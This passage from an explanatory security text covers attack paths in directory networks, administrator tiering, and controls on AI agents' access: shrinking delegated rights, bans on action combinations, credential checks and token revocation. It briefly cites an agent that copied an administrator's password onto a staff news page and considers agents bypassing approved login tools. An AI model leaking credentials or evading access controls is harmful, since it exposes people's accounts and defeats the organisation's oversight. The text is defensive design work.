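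An administrator who is asked about one link at a time may cautiously keep every link on some path, which leaves the target exposed. Asking which link to remove from a whole path guarantees that the administrator closes it. This assumes the administrator can always give up one of the links. Dana's login is an easy choice on Ana's path, but if every link on a path were essential to someone's work, the method would still require the administrator to remove one. Ngo acknowledges in his thesis that some paths can't be cut for this reason, and suggests placing decoy machines on them to detect intruders.

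Ngo tested the method with simulated administrators. On four small artificial networks, where he could calculate the best possible strategy, that strategy needed between 2.4 and 2.6 questions on average. Simpler strategies came within 0.005 of a question, so networks this small can't show whether a more complex strategy is worth using. He reports a clearer advantage for complex strategies on larger networks.

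All of these methods also work on a snapshot of the graph. Ngo found that the best decoy placement for one snapshot performed poorly as people logged in and out.

### Separating administrators' logins by tier

An organisation can also prevent dangerous links from forming in the first place. Microsoft recommends dividing accounts and machines into tiers, which Ngo describes as follows:

- **Tier 0** contains domain controllers, domain administrators and anything else with control over the whole directory.
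- **Tier 1** contains servers, important business applications and the people who administer them.
- **Tier 2** contains ordinary users and their computers.

Two rules separate the tiers. An account may control things only in its own tier or a less privileged one. Nobody may expose a credential from a more privileged tier on a machine in a less privileged one, which rules out Dana's login to the file server.

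Let τ(*v*) be the tier number of node *v*. If everyone follows both rules, every link *u* → *v* satisfies

τ(*u*) ≤ τ(*v*).

The tier number then never falls along a path, so no path from Tier 2 can reach Tier 1 or Tier 0, however long it is. An administrator can confirm this by checking each link separately. The simple rules in the Heat-ray comparison were also local, but they counted links regardless of what each one connected.

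In the example network, Dana and DC belong in Tier 0; Omar, Helpdesk and FILES in Tier 1; and Ana and DESK in Tier 2. Only two of the eight links break the rules, DESK → Omar and FILES → Dana, and both are logins.

The organisation can remove these links and still let everyone do their work. Omar gets one account for desktops and another for servers, each in its own support group, and uses the server account only on Tier 1 machines. Dana gets a separate account for the file server and uses her powerful account only for Tier 0. An intruder with Ana's account can then reach her computer, Omar's desktop account and the desktop support group, but no server.

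Separation is inconvenient for Omar, who has to manage two accounts and may need a second computer. Under pressure, he may be tempted to use the wrong account. Ngo describes networks that start out well separated but become less so as administrators grant extra rights or log in to less privileged machines.

Assigning the tiers is also difficult. Finding the dangerous links would be trivial if every node had a correct tier, but people have overlapping duties and some need temporary access. A machine also has to go in the tier of the most powerful thing it can control, so the server through which Storm-0501 reached its victims' cloud accounts would belong in Tier 0, even if its owners thought of it as routine infrastructure.

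The same check applies to agents. HELPER takes requests from Ana, who is in Tier 2, and acts as Omar, who is in Tier 1. If HELPER is in Tier 2, the link HELPER → Omar breaks the rules, and if it is in Tier 1, the link Ana → HELPER does. The organisation could give HELPER its own Tier 2 identity with the right to reset ordinary employees' passwords, or limit its tools so that Ana's requests can't give her control of Omar's account.

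### Rights that shrink at each delegation

Tiers apply to identities that an organisation has already set up, but an agent can pass access to other agents while it works. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends that privileges shrink at each handover. If *G*₀ is the first agent's set of rights and each later agent receives a subset of the previous agent's, then

*G*₀ ⊇ *G*₁ ⊇ *G*₂ ⊇ …

In a monotonic model, a smaller set of starting rights can't give an agent a larger reach, so no later agent can reach anything that the first one couldn't. This also holds if several agents pool their rights, because all those rights came from *G*₀. Both conclusions depend on the agents getting no credentials from anywhere else and on the software enforcing each limit.

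A smaller grant doesn't necessarily reduce reach. If HELPER has all of Omar's rights and passes on only the right to administer the file server, the second agent directly controls one machine instead of two. It can still reach the domain controller if Dana is logged in to the file server. Passing on fewer rights prevents delegation from adding reach, but someone still has to remove the dangerous links that the first agent's rights lead to.

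The rule can also block legitimate requests to specialised agents. HELPER might reasonably ask a payroll agent to correct an employee's bank details, which HELPER has no right to change. A strict rule would forbid this unless HELPER first received payroll rights, which would increase its reach. An exception for fixed services would avoid this problem, but the payroll agent would then have to check who was really asking, or it could become a confused deputy.

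### Bans on combinations of actions

Even an agent with few rights can do harm by combining permitted actions, as when it copied Dana's password from the maintenance notes to the staff news page. An organisation could forbid any task that both reads those notes and publishes to all staff, while still allowing each action on its own. In a logical attack graph, the ban prevents two conditions of a harmful step from being true at the same time.

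The ban has to apply to the whole task rather than to each agent separately, because otherwise one agent could read the notes and send them to another to publish. The ban also protects only against combinations that someone has thought to list. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and most of them are harmless.

The ban prevents the leak, but it also blocks the task, because Dana had asked for a summary of the maintenance notes on the staff page. A less restrictive rule would let the agent prepare the summary but require Dana to approve the text before it appears. That would work only if she noticed the password, and she might stop reading carefully after approving a hundred harmless summaries.

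### Checks on newly acquired access

An agent may also find or create access that it didn't have when the task began. Zhu and Wang's approach is to check such a resource before the agent can use it. If HELPER acquires a set of credentials *C* and the check approves only a subset *C*′, its reach is

*R*({HELPER} ∪ *C*′)

instead of *R*({HELPER} ∪ *C*). The check can therefore prevent a password in a file from opening a new path.

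The surrounding software has to control every way of using the resource. Once an agent's language model has read Dana's password, deleting the file that contained it won't help, but a login tool that accepts only approved credentials can still reject the password. If the agent can also run any program, it may be able to log in without that tool. Zhu and Wang's design covers only registered kinds of resource, so an unfamiliar kind of credential could fall outside it.

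Checks by people would quickly take up a lot of staff time. If agents carry out 200 tasks a day and acquire three resources for each, and every approval takes a minute, approvals would take ten hours a day. Automatic rules would be faster. They could, for example, approve a temporary storage folder that an agent created for its task and reject any credential belonging to another person. The organisation would then have to decide how to handle resources that the rules don't cover.

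### Withdrawing access from delegated work

If Omar withdraws HELPER's access, the agents it has delegated work to may still hold valid tokens. An agent that delegates to three others, each of which does the same, has 120 agents working under it after four levels. Omar may not know that most of them exist, so the system has to record which token came from which.

Expiry times alone may give less protection than they seem to. Imagine that each token lasts an hour and that an agent can issue a new one-hour token just before its own expires. If Omar withdraws HELPER's access immediately after it receives a token, and nothing checks for this later, a chain of four further agents could keep working for almost five hours. The system can prevent this by applying the shrinking rule to time as well:

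expiry of the new token ≤ expiry of the token it came from.

All access derived from HELPER's token then ends within the hour. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay further, but agents have to renew a five-minute token 12 times as often as a one-hour token.

The system can withdraw access almost immediately if it checks a central record before every action. This makes each action slower, and if the record is unavailable, the system has to either stop all the agents or let them continue unchecked. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage, for example by leaving a server half updated.

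Withdrawing HELPER's tokens doesn't cancel other credentials that it or its delegates have copied. If HELPER or a delegate has read Dana's password, Dana has to change it. Someone also has to find and delete any new accounts the agents have created. When the record of what the agents did is incomplete, the organisation can check the accounts and machines that HELPER could reach at the time.
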